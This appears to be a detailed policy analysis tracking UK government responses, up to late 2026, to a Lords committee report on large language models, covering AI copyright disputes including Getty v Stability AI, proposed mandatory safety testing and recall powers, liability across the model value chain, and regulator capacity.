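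The principles are less clear than the committee suggested, because copyright has never given owners control over every use of a work. People may learn from a book, repeat its facts and imitate its style without permission. The dispute is about whether training is more like those uses or more like making an unauthorised edition, and the committee assumes the answer in its statement of principle. That statement is also hard to reconcile with a later recommendation that the IPO's code should protect creators "whether on an opt-in or opt-out basis". Under an opt-out system, developers may use any work whose owner has not objected, so they can use work without permission if its owner has not heard of the system or cannot operate it.

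The committee proposed five main remedies:

- The government should publish its view on whether copyright law protects rightsholders well enough and, if there was major uncertainty, set out options for changing the law.
- If talks on a voluntary code had failed by spring 2024, ministers should set out options and prepare to end the dispute, by legislation if necessary.
- Developers should make clear whether their web crawlers were collecting material for AI training or for something else.
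- The government should work with licensing bodies and owners of data to create large, high-quality datasets, and use its own purchasing to encourage good practice.
- The code should include a way for rightsholders to check training data.

The request about crawlers came from a problem that DMG Media had described. Publishers need search engines to visit their websites, because search brings readers and revenue. If they cannot tell whether a crawler is collecting pages for a search engine or an AI model, they may lose readers by blocking it. A company that dominates search could therefore obtain training material that publishers would have refused to give a smaller firm.

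The proposal for checking training data was the most important of the five for enforcement, since rightsholders who do not know what a developer copied would struggle to sue or ask for a fee. Google DeepMind said such schemes would be technically challenging. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that developers had designed the systems and should have built in record-keeping from the start. A perfect record would make the legal question much easier to bring before a court, but would not resolve it.

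### The failed code and the 2024 letters

The IPO had brought developers and rightsholders together to write a voluntary code, which the government first promised for summer 2023. On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee published its report, ministers said the group would not reach agreement. Conway had warned that the talks would fail unless the government and technology firms first acknowledged how copyright law applied. The two sides disagreed about whether developers needed permission at all, so it is unclear what a code could have regulated.

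The government's formal reply in May 2024 did not give the view the committee had asked for. According to Stowell, ministers acknowledged the purpose of copyright but would not say whether they supported applying it to LLMs or would change the law, and suggested that they did not want to affect current court cases. In the letter where she called their record "inadequate and deteriorating", she accepted that the government should not interpret the law for the courts, but said it could still announce that it would remove the uncertainty. She was right, because ministers can tell Parliament what the law should be without telling judges how to interpret the existing law.

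Stowell also called the government's inaction "a de facto endorsement" of what technology firms were doing. That goes a little too far, because ministers had reasons to hesitate unrelated to sympathy for developers. But the delay favoured developers over rightsholders, because training continued and became normal in the meantime. Stowell asked whether a few large publishers would get licensing deals while many smaller ones missed out.

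Two weeks later Donelan accepted that the law might need clarifying and that new technical solutions might be necessary. She had agreed with her American counterpart to discuss greater transparency about training data and outputs. After the general election in July, the question passed to a Labour government.

### The opt-out proposal and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

On 17 December 2024 the new government opened a consultation on four options. The government could leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception from which rightsholders could opt out, along with rules on transparency. Ministers preferred the last option. The European Union already had a similar exception, and owners of online works who want to opt out of it must say so in a machine-readable form.

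Only about 3 per cent of those who responded online supported the proposal, which was the government's preferred option. Many in the creative industries thought an opt-out would be impractical and an exception would reduce the value of their work. The committee had already heard two of the objections: Getty Images said that the law required permission in advance, and Publishers' Licensing Services said that models could not easily unlearn what they had learned. Some AI companies and researchers thought the plan was too restrictive, because other countries would still have looser rules.

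The UK Government reported that the consultation received 11,520 responses, most from the creative side and many based on template letters. The count is therefore a poor measure of public opinion. The responses were still a serious political problem for ministers, who had presented the opt-out as a compromise and found that neither side wanted it.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, used a government bill about data to propose rules on copyright. The Lords passed her first amendments in January 2025, while the consultation was still open. The amendments would have required developers to reveal the identity and purpose of their crawlers and the works they had collected, in effect turning two of the committee's five remedies into law.

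The Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed the amendments. In May and June peers repeatedly voted for new versions focused on transparency, and MPs repeatedly rejected them. More than 400 people from the creative industries, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter supporting Kidron. Ministers said they did not want to legislate on one part of the problem before considering the whole consultation.

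The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025 without the transparency duty. Instead, the Act required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the report as part of a compromise. It was a poor compromise for the peers, who had wanted developers to disclose information.

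### Getty Images v Stability AI

Meanwhile, the courts had been considering a claim that Getty Images brought in January 2023. Getty licenses photographs, and it accused Stability AI of copying millions of them to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The case seemed likely to answer the main question, but Getty abandoned its claims about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped its copyright claims about the pictures the model produced.

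Getty had pursued the training claims until closing submissions. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed them in a later High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), but insisted that the order record how they had ended, so that no one could later suggest the court had decided them. In her main judgment, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), she had said that Getty might still be able to sue over training in the country where it had happened.

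The remaining copyright claim was about importing the model. Someone can infringe copyright by importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", even if somebody else made it abroad. Under section 27 of the 1988 Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain. Getty therefore claimed that the model was an infringing copy when people downloaded it in Britain.

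Smith rejected that argument on 4 November 2025 in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). She accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a set of weights. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that a model which neither stores nor reproduces the photographs is not one, even though Stability AI had copied them in the process of making it. In a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she described the weights as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training.

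Both readings have merit. Smith's keeps the ordinary meaning of "copy", while Getty's would stop a company from avoiding British law by training a model on rented computers abroad and then offering it to British users. Smith thought reasonable lawyers might disagree. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point new and important, with possible consequences for software in general. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against her separate finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks through watermarks in generated images.

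Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A victory for Getty would probably affect open models most, because British users download the model itself. British users of a closed model may receive only its answers, so it is harder to argue that anyone has imported anything. Copyright law could then put more pressure on open developers than on closed ones, although the committee wanted new rules to favour neither.

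The case has largely confirmed the committee's fears about waiting for the courts. The committee had warned that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, and Rob Sherman of Meta had told it that the issues could take "a decade or more" to resolve. Almost four years after Getty sued, the court has made no ruling on training, and a freelance illustrator could not have afforded to get that far. In a statement reported by BusinessCloud, Getty said it had spent millions of pounds on proceedings against a single company and asked governments for stronger transparency rules.

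### The government's 2026 report and what followed

On 18 March 2026, ministers published the report and impact assessment that the Act required. They no longer preferred an opt-out exception and did not choose another policy. The UK Government said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that reform would help both the economy and the public. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called this "essentially a pause and reset". This was the second time in three years that ministers had dropped a proposal for a wider data mining exception.

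They gave a lack of evidence as their reason. They did not know whether looser rules would bring much AI investment to the UK, or how an exception would affect the market for licences when most training takes place in the countries with the most permissive laws. This uncertainty counts against confident claims from either side. It is a weaker reason for postponing transparency, because disclosure would provide some of the missing evidence about which works developers use and what they pay for.

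The government planned to develop best practice on transparency with industry and watch how transparency rules worked in the EU and parts of the United States. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market, which was growing, though companies kept most terms private. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and others, had told the consultation that few deals benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small. Small payments are almost inevitable because models are trained on so many works. If a developer paid £100 million for a billion works and divided the money equally, each work would earn 10p. Some of the money also goes to companies that did not create the material, such as Reddit, which has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train models on its users' posts.

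By then the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had held another inquiry, on AI and copyright, and the government promised to consider its findings. In the Commons, ministers faced pressure over what they had already announced. *Protect creators' rights*, a petition by Phelan that opened in April 2026, called for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyright works they use. It passed 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government response. On 27 August the government said it was reviewing how creators could control their work online, and that the review would help it decide whether such a duty was appropriate.

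In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, asked which minister and department led on the subject after a reorganisation of government. She also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), which the government had planned for the summer, and when it would publish its review of creator control. She wanted answers by 30 October. Stowell had complained in 2024 that copyright lacked "senior political heft", and this still seems to be a problem.

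### Publishers' content in Google search

The most concrete help for publishers came from competition law. Since September 2023, Google had let websites opt out of having their pages used to train its Gemini models. But the summaries in AI Overviews relied on the same crawler as ordinary search, so a publisher that wanted to stay out of them also had to limit how its pages appeared in search. DMG Media had described this dilemma to the committee.

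In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of Google's AI features in search and out of training for its other AI models, and in June it imposed this rule along with others. The committee had wanted clearer information about crawlers partly to stop large firms from exploiting their dominance in a neighbouring market. The CMA's rule addresses that problem more directly than labelling crawlers would.

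The rule binds only Google, and it lets publishers refuse but does not entitle them to payment. A newspaper that withdraws its articles will earn nothing from them unless Google decides to buy a licence, and Google may be able to summarise the same events from someone else's reporting.

### The law in December 2026

| Activity | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Copying works in the UK to train a commercial model without a licence | Infringement unless an exception applies, according to the government; no court has ruled on training |
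| Copying works for non-commercial research by someone with lawful access | Allowed under section 29A |
| Copying and training abroad | The law of that country applies |
| Bringing a model trained abroad into the UK | Not infringement if the model contains no copies, according to the High Court; Getty has appealed |
| Producing output that includes a substantial part of a work | May infringe; both the user and the provider could be liable |
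| Keeping training data secret | No general duty in copyright law to disclose it |

As written, these rules are among the strictest in the major economies. Japan and Singapore have exceptions that can cover commercial AI development, and the EU has its opt-out. But the large developers told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. After the Getty judgment, the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concluded that British copyright law will not reach companies that train abroad. Unless the Court of Appeal disagrees, Camrose's prediction about training abroad was correct.

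The law is therefore most likely to affect firms that work in Britain. The UK Government found that many British start-ups fine-tune foreign models on specialised data and are less able than large companies to move this work abroad. A small firm in Leeds, for example, may need a licence for a few thousand medical articles, even though the American company whose model it uses may have copied millions of works without one. This helps neither the creators the committee wanted to protect nor the smaller companies it wanted to encourage.

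The committee's five remedies have fared as follows.

| Remedy | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A published government view on whether the law is adequate | Partly done | Ministers explained the law and set out options, but reached no conclusion on what should replace it |
| A way to end the dispute if talks failed by spring 2024 | Not done | The options came more than six months late, and the dispute continues |
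| Disclosure of what crawlers are for | Partly done | Some developers identify their training crawlers voluntarily, and Google faces rules on AI features in search, but no general duty exists |
| Larger licensed datasets | Partly done | Private licensing has grown, and the government is developing a Creative Content Exchange for digital material |
| A way to check training data | Not done | The code failed, Parliament dropped the duty from the 2025 Act, and ministers are still reviewing the idea |

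The verdict on datasets is the most generous, because most of the growth has come from private deals, some of which would probably have happened without the committee. In March 2026 the government said only that it would "identify and assess further levers" to improve access to valuable data. The lack of a way to check training data has had the widest effects, since it also makes licences harder to negotiate and infringement harder to prove. Ministers could require disclosure without first deciding whether developers must pay, and most respondents to their consultation supported a disclosure requirement.

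## Mandatory safety tests, liability and the regulators

In 2023 the British government relied on developers' voluntary cooperation for safety testing, much as it did for information about training data. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not expect that cooperation to last. Although it had complained that ministers focused too much on safety, it asked for more state power over the most advanced models than ministers had then proposed.

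### Why the committee distrusted voluntary agreements

The committee welcomed the promises that leading developers had made in June 2023 and at the AI Safety Summit, but thought it "naïve" to believe they would be enough in the long term. The people who made them might not stay in charge. In November 2023, while the committee was still holding hearings, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within a week. A different chief executive could have dropped an informal agreement with the British government. The committee also doubted that relations between governments and technology firms would stay friendly, given the disputes and lawsuits of the previous 25 years. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, accepted that Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese firms, although China was likely to produce highly capable models.

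If someone released a dangerous model, no British body clearly had the power to order its recall. Camrose suggested that the developer might break an existing rule and face a penalty. The committee was not reassured, because no safety benchmark had legal standing and it was unclear who would be liable. The Health and Safety Executive and some other bodies have comparable powers, but these seemed unsuited to software used throughout the economy.

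Others in Parliament soon raised doubts about the voluntary system. In May 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the science committee were worried by press claims that the AI Safety Institute could not get some models for testing before release. Six months later Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the Institute had tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both before and after release, according to Hansard. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work with willing companies, but little evidence about unwilling ones, which were the committee's main concern.

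### The powers it wanted

The committee recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, chiefly to catch the abilities that might lead to a catastrophe. It wanted five things to go with them:

- an expectation that developers would share the results with the government, and with regulators where appropriate
- power to make a developer follow safety recommendations
- power to suspend a model's release
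- power to order a market recall if there was a credible threat to public safety
- power, in the same circumstances, to order websites to take a model down

These powers would work much better on closed models than on open ones, because nobody can undo an open release. A take-down notice only makes new copies harder to find. Regulators would therefore have to rely almost entirely on testing open models before release. The committee also insisted that the tests must not create undue barriers to the market, "particularly to open access providers". It did not explain what should happen if a small developer could not afford the tests needed to show whether its open model was safe to publish.

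### Which models the tests would cover

The committee considered defining the dangerous models by their size, the computing power used to train them, their cost, their general ability or their ability to do particular harmful things. It thought ability was probably the most important measure and the hardest to use, and preferred a combination of measures that could change with the technology.

Choosing which models to test by their abilities is partly circular, since nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. Computing power is a cruder measure, but a developer can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A threshold like this can miss a small model that has learned one dangerous skill very well. It can also go out of date as developers get more from the same computing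 power. A workable system might use computing power to decide which models to examine first, then test their abilities to decide how to treat them.

Setting a pass mark for the tests would also be difficult, Adriano Koshiyama of the audit firm Holistic AI thought, especially as developers have the skills to build safeguards while the businesses that use their models face most of the consequences of failure. The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to set the pass mark after consulting industry, regulators and civil society. The institute had no regulatory powers, but its standard would have been the basis for legal orders to stop a product.

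### Whether the powers needed a new law

Witnesses disagreed about whether Parliament should pass a comprehensive law on foundation models. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted to start early and said developers should not get a "free pass". She pointed out that governments had managed to regulate medicine and air travel, which are also technical. The Glenlead Centre warned that without its own law Britain would become a "rule-taker", because businesses would follow stricter rules made elsewhere. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries warned that quick rules might be bad ones, but that if Parliament waited for harm to appear, it might spend years on a complicated law to undo established business models, as she thought had happened with the Online Safety Act.

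The committee sided with the cautious witnesses, but it ruled out only an extensive law solely on LLMs. Its position would still allow a short Act on dangerous AI systems of every kind, or an amendment to an existing law.

Some legislation would have been necessary, because ministers cannot force a company to withdraw a lawful product unless the law gives them that power. Without new legislation, a developer could still agree to share its test results, and a government department could put safety conditions in a contract to buy a model. The committee asked for "clearly defined powers" but did not say which law should contain them, so ministers could agree with the recommendation and still put off legislating.

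The committee said the technology was too new and uncertain for a full statute. The same objection applies to some extent to a recall power, since someone has to decide what counts as a credible threat. Compulsory testing is easier to defend because it helps to produce the knowledge, which nobody yet has, needed to write detailed rules about how to build a model.

### What ten regulators told the committee

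The committee's letters to ten of Britain's roughly 90 regulators produced staffing figures, which it published as "indicative". The numbers are full-time equivalents.

| Regulator | AI governance staff | Data scientists and other technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 0, but more than 20 did related work | 60 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | "A much larger number" on AI-related issues |
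| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 data scientists |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0 | 12, supported by 20 technologists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 |
| Ofqual (examinations) | 0 | "A range of data experts" |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82, plus machine learning experts |
| Financial Conduct Authority | No comparable figure; 3 in its AI Lab | More than 75 |
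| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 |

Six of the ten regulators reported no specialists in AI governance. The nine other than the Financial Conduct Authority had the equivalent of 12 between them, nine of whom worked for the Information Commissioner. The figures exaggerate some gaps because regulators describe jobs differently. Ofcom, for example, had no dedicated governance staff but was one of the better prepared. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was in the worst position. It had no specialists of either kind and little money to hire any, although the committee thought LLMs were particularly prone to discrimination.

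Several regulators lacked the expertise to audit a model or the power to demand information from its developer. Their powers to punish also varied, so similar failures might have very different consequences from one sector to another. The committee wanted standard powers of investigation for the main regulators, and penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. The Royal Academy of Engineering said that no regulator was directly responsible for some problems that occur in every sector, such as inaccurate answers.

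The White Paper's central support teams were supposed to fill these gaps. DSIT told the committee that the teams had 23 staff, of whom 10 evaluated risk and 13 worked on analysis, co-ordination and delivery. The second group had about one person for every seven regulators. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom still did not know what form the support would take. The committee said the slow progress reflected the government's priorities.

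Donelan largely confirmed this in her reply of April 2024. She said the government had first set up the team that assessed risk, and would set up formal co-ordination between regulators next. The committee had asked for an update on staffing, and she listed the professions in the risk team but did not say how many people it employed. The AI Safety Institute, by contrast, had already recruited 30 technical experts.

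Donelan also cited £10 million to prepare regulators, but admitted it would not solve everything. Split equally among 90 regulators, that would be about £110,000 each, enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. In May she cited more than £100 million for "AI innovation and regulation", but most of it was for research. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, worried that regulators had too little money compared with the developers they had to oversee.

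The arrangements still looked incomplete in 2026. In a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker was still asking for the White Paper's principles to have statutory force. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found in September that many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Three years earlier, the White Paper had made co-ordination one of the central teams' main jobs.

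### Who is liable when a model causes harm

Zoë Webster, director of data and AI at BT, told the committee that her company might be held responsible for faults in a foundation model when "we have no idea what data it was trained on". BT also would not know how the developer had tested the model or what its limits were. She said this uncertainty was holding back adoption.

It can be hard to tell who is at fault when a language model causes harm. For example, a developer might train a model, a software company might adapt it for customer service, and a bank might put the adapted version on its website, where it gives a customer ruinous advice. The fault might lie in the original training, the adaptation or the bank's decision to use a chatbot for financial advice. The Alan Turing Institute called this the problem of "many hands". The customer can see only the bank's role, and the bank may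 have no way to find out what went wrong.

Microsoft said developers could not reduce the risks of the many later uses of their models because they would see so little of those uses. Both this point and Webster's are fair. The developer knows the model and the business knows what it is using the model for, so making either responsible for everything would be unreasonable. John McDermid of York said that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the airline has made a mistake, such as poor maintenance. He did not think the comparison was exact, but he considered LLMs "far too complex to transfer liability to the user".

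Regulators differed on how far their powers extended. The Information Commissioner's Office thought it could act against anyone in the chain, while Ofcom focused on the services people use. The Equality and Human Rights Commission also believed it could reach developers, but the committee pointed out that the commission might have to seek information through an intermediary and might not succeed.

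On McDermid's suggestion, the committee asked the government to refer the question of liability to the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. The review would cover the whole LLM value chain, including open models. The committee also wanted ministers to publish an initial position and a timetable.

In her reply, Donelan accepted much of Webster's complaint. The government's early findings were that businesses might be "on the hook" for risks they could not fully understand, and that existing laws made it hard to hold developers to account for some of the risks they created. Ministers were consulting "legal experts", but Donelan did not mention the Law Commission. She promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office that July.

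In July 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper on AI, which described cases in which nobody might be liable for what a system did, but it proposed no reforms. That September it added two projects to its programme, one on product liability and one on automated decisions by public bodies. Neither is the review that the committee requested. The product liability project could help consumers, because lawyers disagree about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, covers software. But the Act lets people claim compensation for injury and damage to private property, so it does not settle who should bear the loss when one business sells a faulty model to another.

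The problem Webster described remained in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that used their systems. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever was best able to prevent the harm.

### Standards and audits

The committee's most immediate proposal was accredited standards and common audit methods. A standard would describe good practice, for example in testing a model for bias or reporting incidents, and an auditor would check whether a company followed it. Private auditors could do most of the auditing, as they do in finance, because regulators could not examine every model and use. BT suggested that developers should also supply a standard "model card", a short document explaining how they built a model and how customers should use it. The government could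 encourage this by requiring companies that bid for relevant public contracts to show that they met high standards.

Recognised audits would help with several of the committee's other concerns. A company that passed one would find it easier to win customers, and a court could decide who was at fault by comparing a developer's conduct with an accepted standard. But companies choose and pay their financial auditors, who may be reluctant to lose a client, and AI audits could have the same problem. Audits also need good tests, and Angela McLean had told the committee that the AI Safety Institute still had to invent them.

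Donelan agreed that standards were important. She said industry should lead their development and pointed to the AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations take part in it. She set no deadline for an accredited system of audits. In October 2026 ministers were still preparing support for "AI verification", which means checking developers' claims about how they build and test their systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), details would follow "in the coming months".

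### The promised bill

Successive governments agreed with the committee that voluntary testing would not be enough forever, but neither the Conservatives nor Labour had introduced a bill on advanced models by early December 2026. Donelan wrote that some binding measures would "ultimately be required" once the understanding of risk had matured, but she set no measurable threshold for this. Compulsory tests would have been one of the quickest ways to improve that understanding. She agreed that a law solely on LLMs would be premature, and did not comment on suspension, recall or take-down.

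Labour initially went further. In a debate in November 2024, Vallance promised a bill that would put the Institute on a statutory footing and place binding requirements on the leading developers. Yet when asked about mandatory testing in the same debate, he called the voluntary model "the correct one", according to Hansard, because it made large companies want to work with the Institute. Companies may indeed share more with a partner than with an enforcer, but his answer left it unclear what the new law would require developers to do.

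In January 2025 the government accepted that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said it would "shortly" consult on proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). By July its emphasis had changed. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark was asked about statutory powers for the Institute and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This did not really answer the question, because the Institute often tests general-purpose models before anyone uses them for a particular purpose.

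In September 2026, peers called for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch". They wanted the government to be able to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had no bill to announce that month. In a letter to the Labour MP Liam Byrne, he said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

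The following month, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. This example supports the Lords committee's argument that rules need capable regulators. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, while the Institute's hundred or more technical experts can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Narayan also urged companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, but he had no general power to enforce this.

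### Testing and enforcement in late 2026

Access to models before release was still voluntary in November, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs, chaired by Byrne, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Voluntary co-operation did not guarantee that the Institute would see a new model, or that anyone would act if the Institute and the developer disagreed about its safety. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to halt deployment, independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reports and adequate rules on liability. The Lords committee had asked for many of these missing measures in February 2024.

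The MPs also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Carnegie UK had told the Lords inquiry in 2023 that health and safety law, which rests on general duties of this kind, had proved remarkably durable. A general duty is less likely to go out of date than a list of banned features, but developers would be less sure what it required.

Ministers have meanwhile tried to add narrower powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that August's amendments would let a senior minister order companies in sectors such as energy, water and health to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove its products. An order against an AI developer would resemble a recall within those sectors, but it would go to the developer's customers, on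 grounds of national security, and everyone else could keep using the model.

Another amendment, tabled on 19 October, covers cyber security incidents involving AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how these incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) argued in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, it could provide a legal basis for compulsory testing, though much would depend on the later regulations. A month after the amendment was tabled, the MPs still considered the lack of statutory access to models a gap.

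The European Union already has most of the powers the Lords committee wanted. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, order developers to reduce serious risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, that independent experts should check developers' work, and that AI should be a force for good. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called these principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", which he intends to pursue when Britain holds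 the G20 presidency in 2027.

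## The call to rebalance strategy and the answers of two governments

The committee complained mainly that ministers paid too much attention to safety and too little to industry, research and the everyday use of AI, though it also wanted stronger powers over dangerous models. The Conservative government rejected the complaint. Labour, which took office in July 2024, adopted much of the strategy the committee had wanted, though apparently for its own reasons.

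### Evidence that policy had tilted

In paragraphs 68 to 82, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee based its case for rebalancing strategy mainly on the institutional changes of 2023. Ministers had disbanded two advisory bodies with broad interests and turned a taskforce meant to build British capability into a safety institute. The taskforce's new advisory board drew its members from AI research and national security.

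Viscount Camrose said that about £400 million was planned for the Institute by the end of the decade, including £100 million over its first two financial years, and that most of its spending would go on safety research. The £100 million matches the taskforce's original funding and is presumably the same money. If so, ministers announced it for building British capability and then assigned most of it to safety. The Institute's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which less than £5 million was for costs such as salaries.

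Wendy Hall thought safety was important but said the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". The Open Data Institute said the agenda for the AI Safety Summit reflected a narrow view of risk shaped largely by big technology firms.

The three people who answered for the government did not fully agree. Angela McLean said the work was still balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, said there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge", which the government should address before it could really think about opportunities. Camrose conceded that the tone had shifted between innovation and risk, and hoped to give them equal emphasis in future.

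McLean denied the tilt, while Hogarth more or less accepted it and gave a reason. Both could be right, because McLean was describing the government's work as a whole and Hogarth only the part he ran. The committee had good evidence that ministers' attention had shifted, but weaker evidence that spending had, since ministers had also promised £1.4 billion for computing that year. This evidence supports the committee's request that ministers "recalibrate" their rhetoric and attention better than it supports the broader verdict that they had struck the wrong balance between innovation and risk.

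### Whether leadership in safety needs a strong industry

The committee also argued that Britain could not lead on AI safety for long without thriving companies and universities to attract and keep technical experts. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that people who worked on commercial models gained the skills most needed for safety work. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards if it failed to become a hub for developing and using LLMs.

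Later events support only part of this argument. According to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), an update on its strategy, the Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested 30 frontier models by January 2026. It also chaired an international network of bodies that evaluate AI. Britain achieved this without a British-owned frontier developer, so a country can evidently lead in testing models that foreign companies build. Draief's own warning was about a country not involved in "building or testing" models.

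He was right about skills, however. The Institute hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, so it did need people with commercial experience, though not necessarily at British companies. It also depends on foreign developers for access to their models. Ministers might find it easier to influence a leading British developer, but they might also be reluctant to hold it back.

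Some of the staff for the government's new AI investment fund were to come from the Institute, according to IT Pro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Spending on safety had therefore helped build expertise that ministers later used to support industry. Treating safety and industry as rivals for funding can obscure this benefit.

### Computing power, skills and a national LLM

In 2023 ministers promised £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a quintillion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a set of machines for researchers, then added £500 million in November. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind thought these were the right ingredients, but Microsoft alone planned to spend £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years. The committee concluded that the government could not afford to keep pace. It recommended incentives for private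 investment, with an emphasis on energy efficiency, and fair access for researchers and small firms. Computing costs were making work on LLMs unaffordable for universities, and Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow wanted a "national resource" for these institutions.

McLean called for secondments between industry, government and regulators, and for better pay and conditions to attract public servants with technical skills. The committee took up the idea of secondments and asked ministers to appoint ethicists and social scientists as advisers to the Institute. It also wanted more help for companies that grow out of university research. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult suggested trying to keep such companies in British ownership even if they expanded in the United States.

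The most ambitious proposal was a national, or "sovereign", LLM for government and public services. The committee considered three ways to get one. Buying an existing commercial model would be quick and cheap, but the government would have little control over its safeguards, bias and handling of data. Building one from scratch would give more control, but would require expensive research of a kind government does badly. The committee preferred to commission a developer to train a model to official safety and ethical standards. The government would then run the model under licence on its own secure computers, and departments could adapt smaller versions to their own work. The committee thought it was too early to use LLMs in the legal system or critical infrastructure.

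Epoch estimated that building and maintaining the infrastructure for an LLM would cost $300–600 million. Renting the cloud computing to train one might cost $40–100 million, if enough was available. The rental figure is closer to what the committee had in mind, but it excludes salaries and the cost of running the finished model. The committee also expected the cost of the most advanced models to rise steeply, so a model trained for $100 million would soon have fallen behind, and the government would have had to pay for another.

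Commissioning a model would also have done more to protect the government's data than to make the government independent, because the developer could still raise the price of the licence or stop improving the model. Running an open access model on government computers might have avoided much of this dependence at a lower cost, but the committee did not assess it as a separate option. Camrose could see the advantages of a sovereign LLM "in principle" but wanted to wait for more evidence.

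### The Conservative reply and the letters of 2024

DSIT's first response was defensive. "The future of AI is safe AI," a spokesperson said in Silicon UK's article *Lords*, published shortly after the report. The formal reply, published on 2 May 2024, was friendlier. Donelan (2024) agreed that LLMs would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet and welcomed the committee's support for her general approach. The government promised to respond to each recommendation but addressed all 61 conclusions and recommendations in eight groups, so it is often hard to tell whether ministers had accepted a particular one.

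Donelan answered the charge of imbalance with spending figures. The government had invested more than £3.5 billion in AI since 2014, including £1.5 billion for computing, £370 million for British AI companies and £290 million for skills. The Institute's £100 million was less than 3 per cent of the total. But this compares a decade of other spending with the Institute's first two years, and the total includes money for a supercomputer that did not yet exist. It is also hard to tell from a ten-year total whether priorities had changed in 2023.

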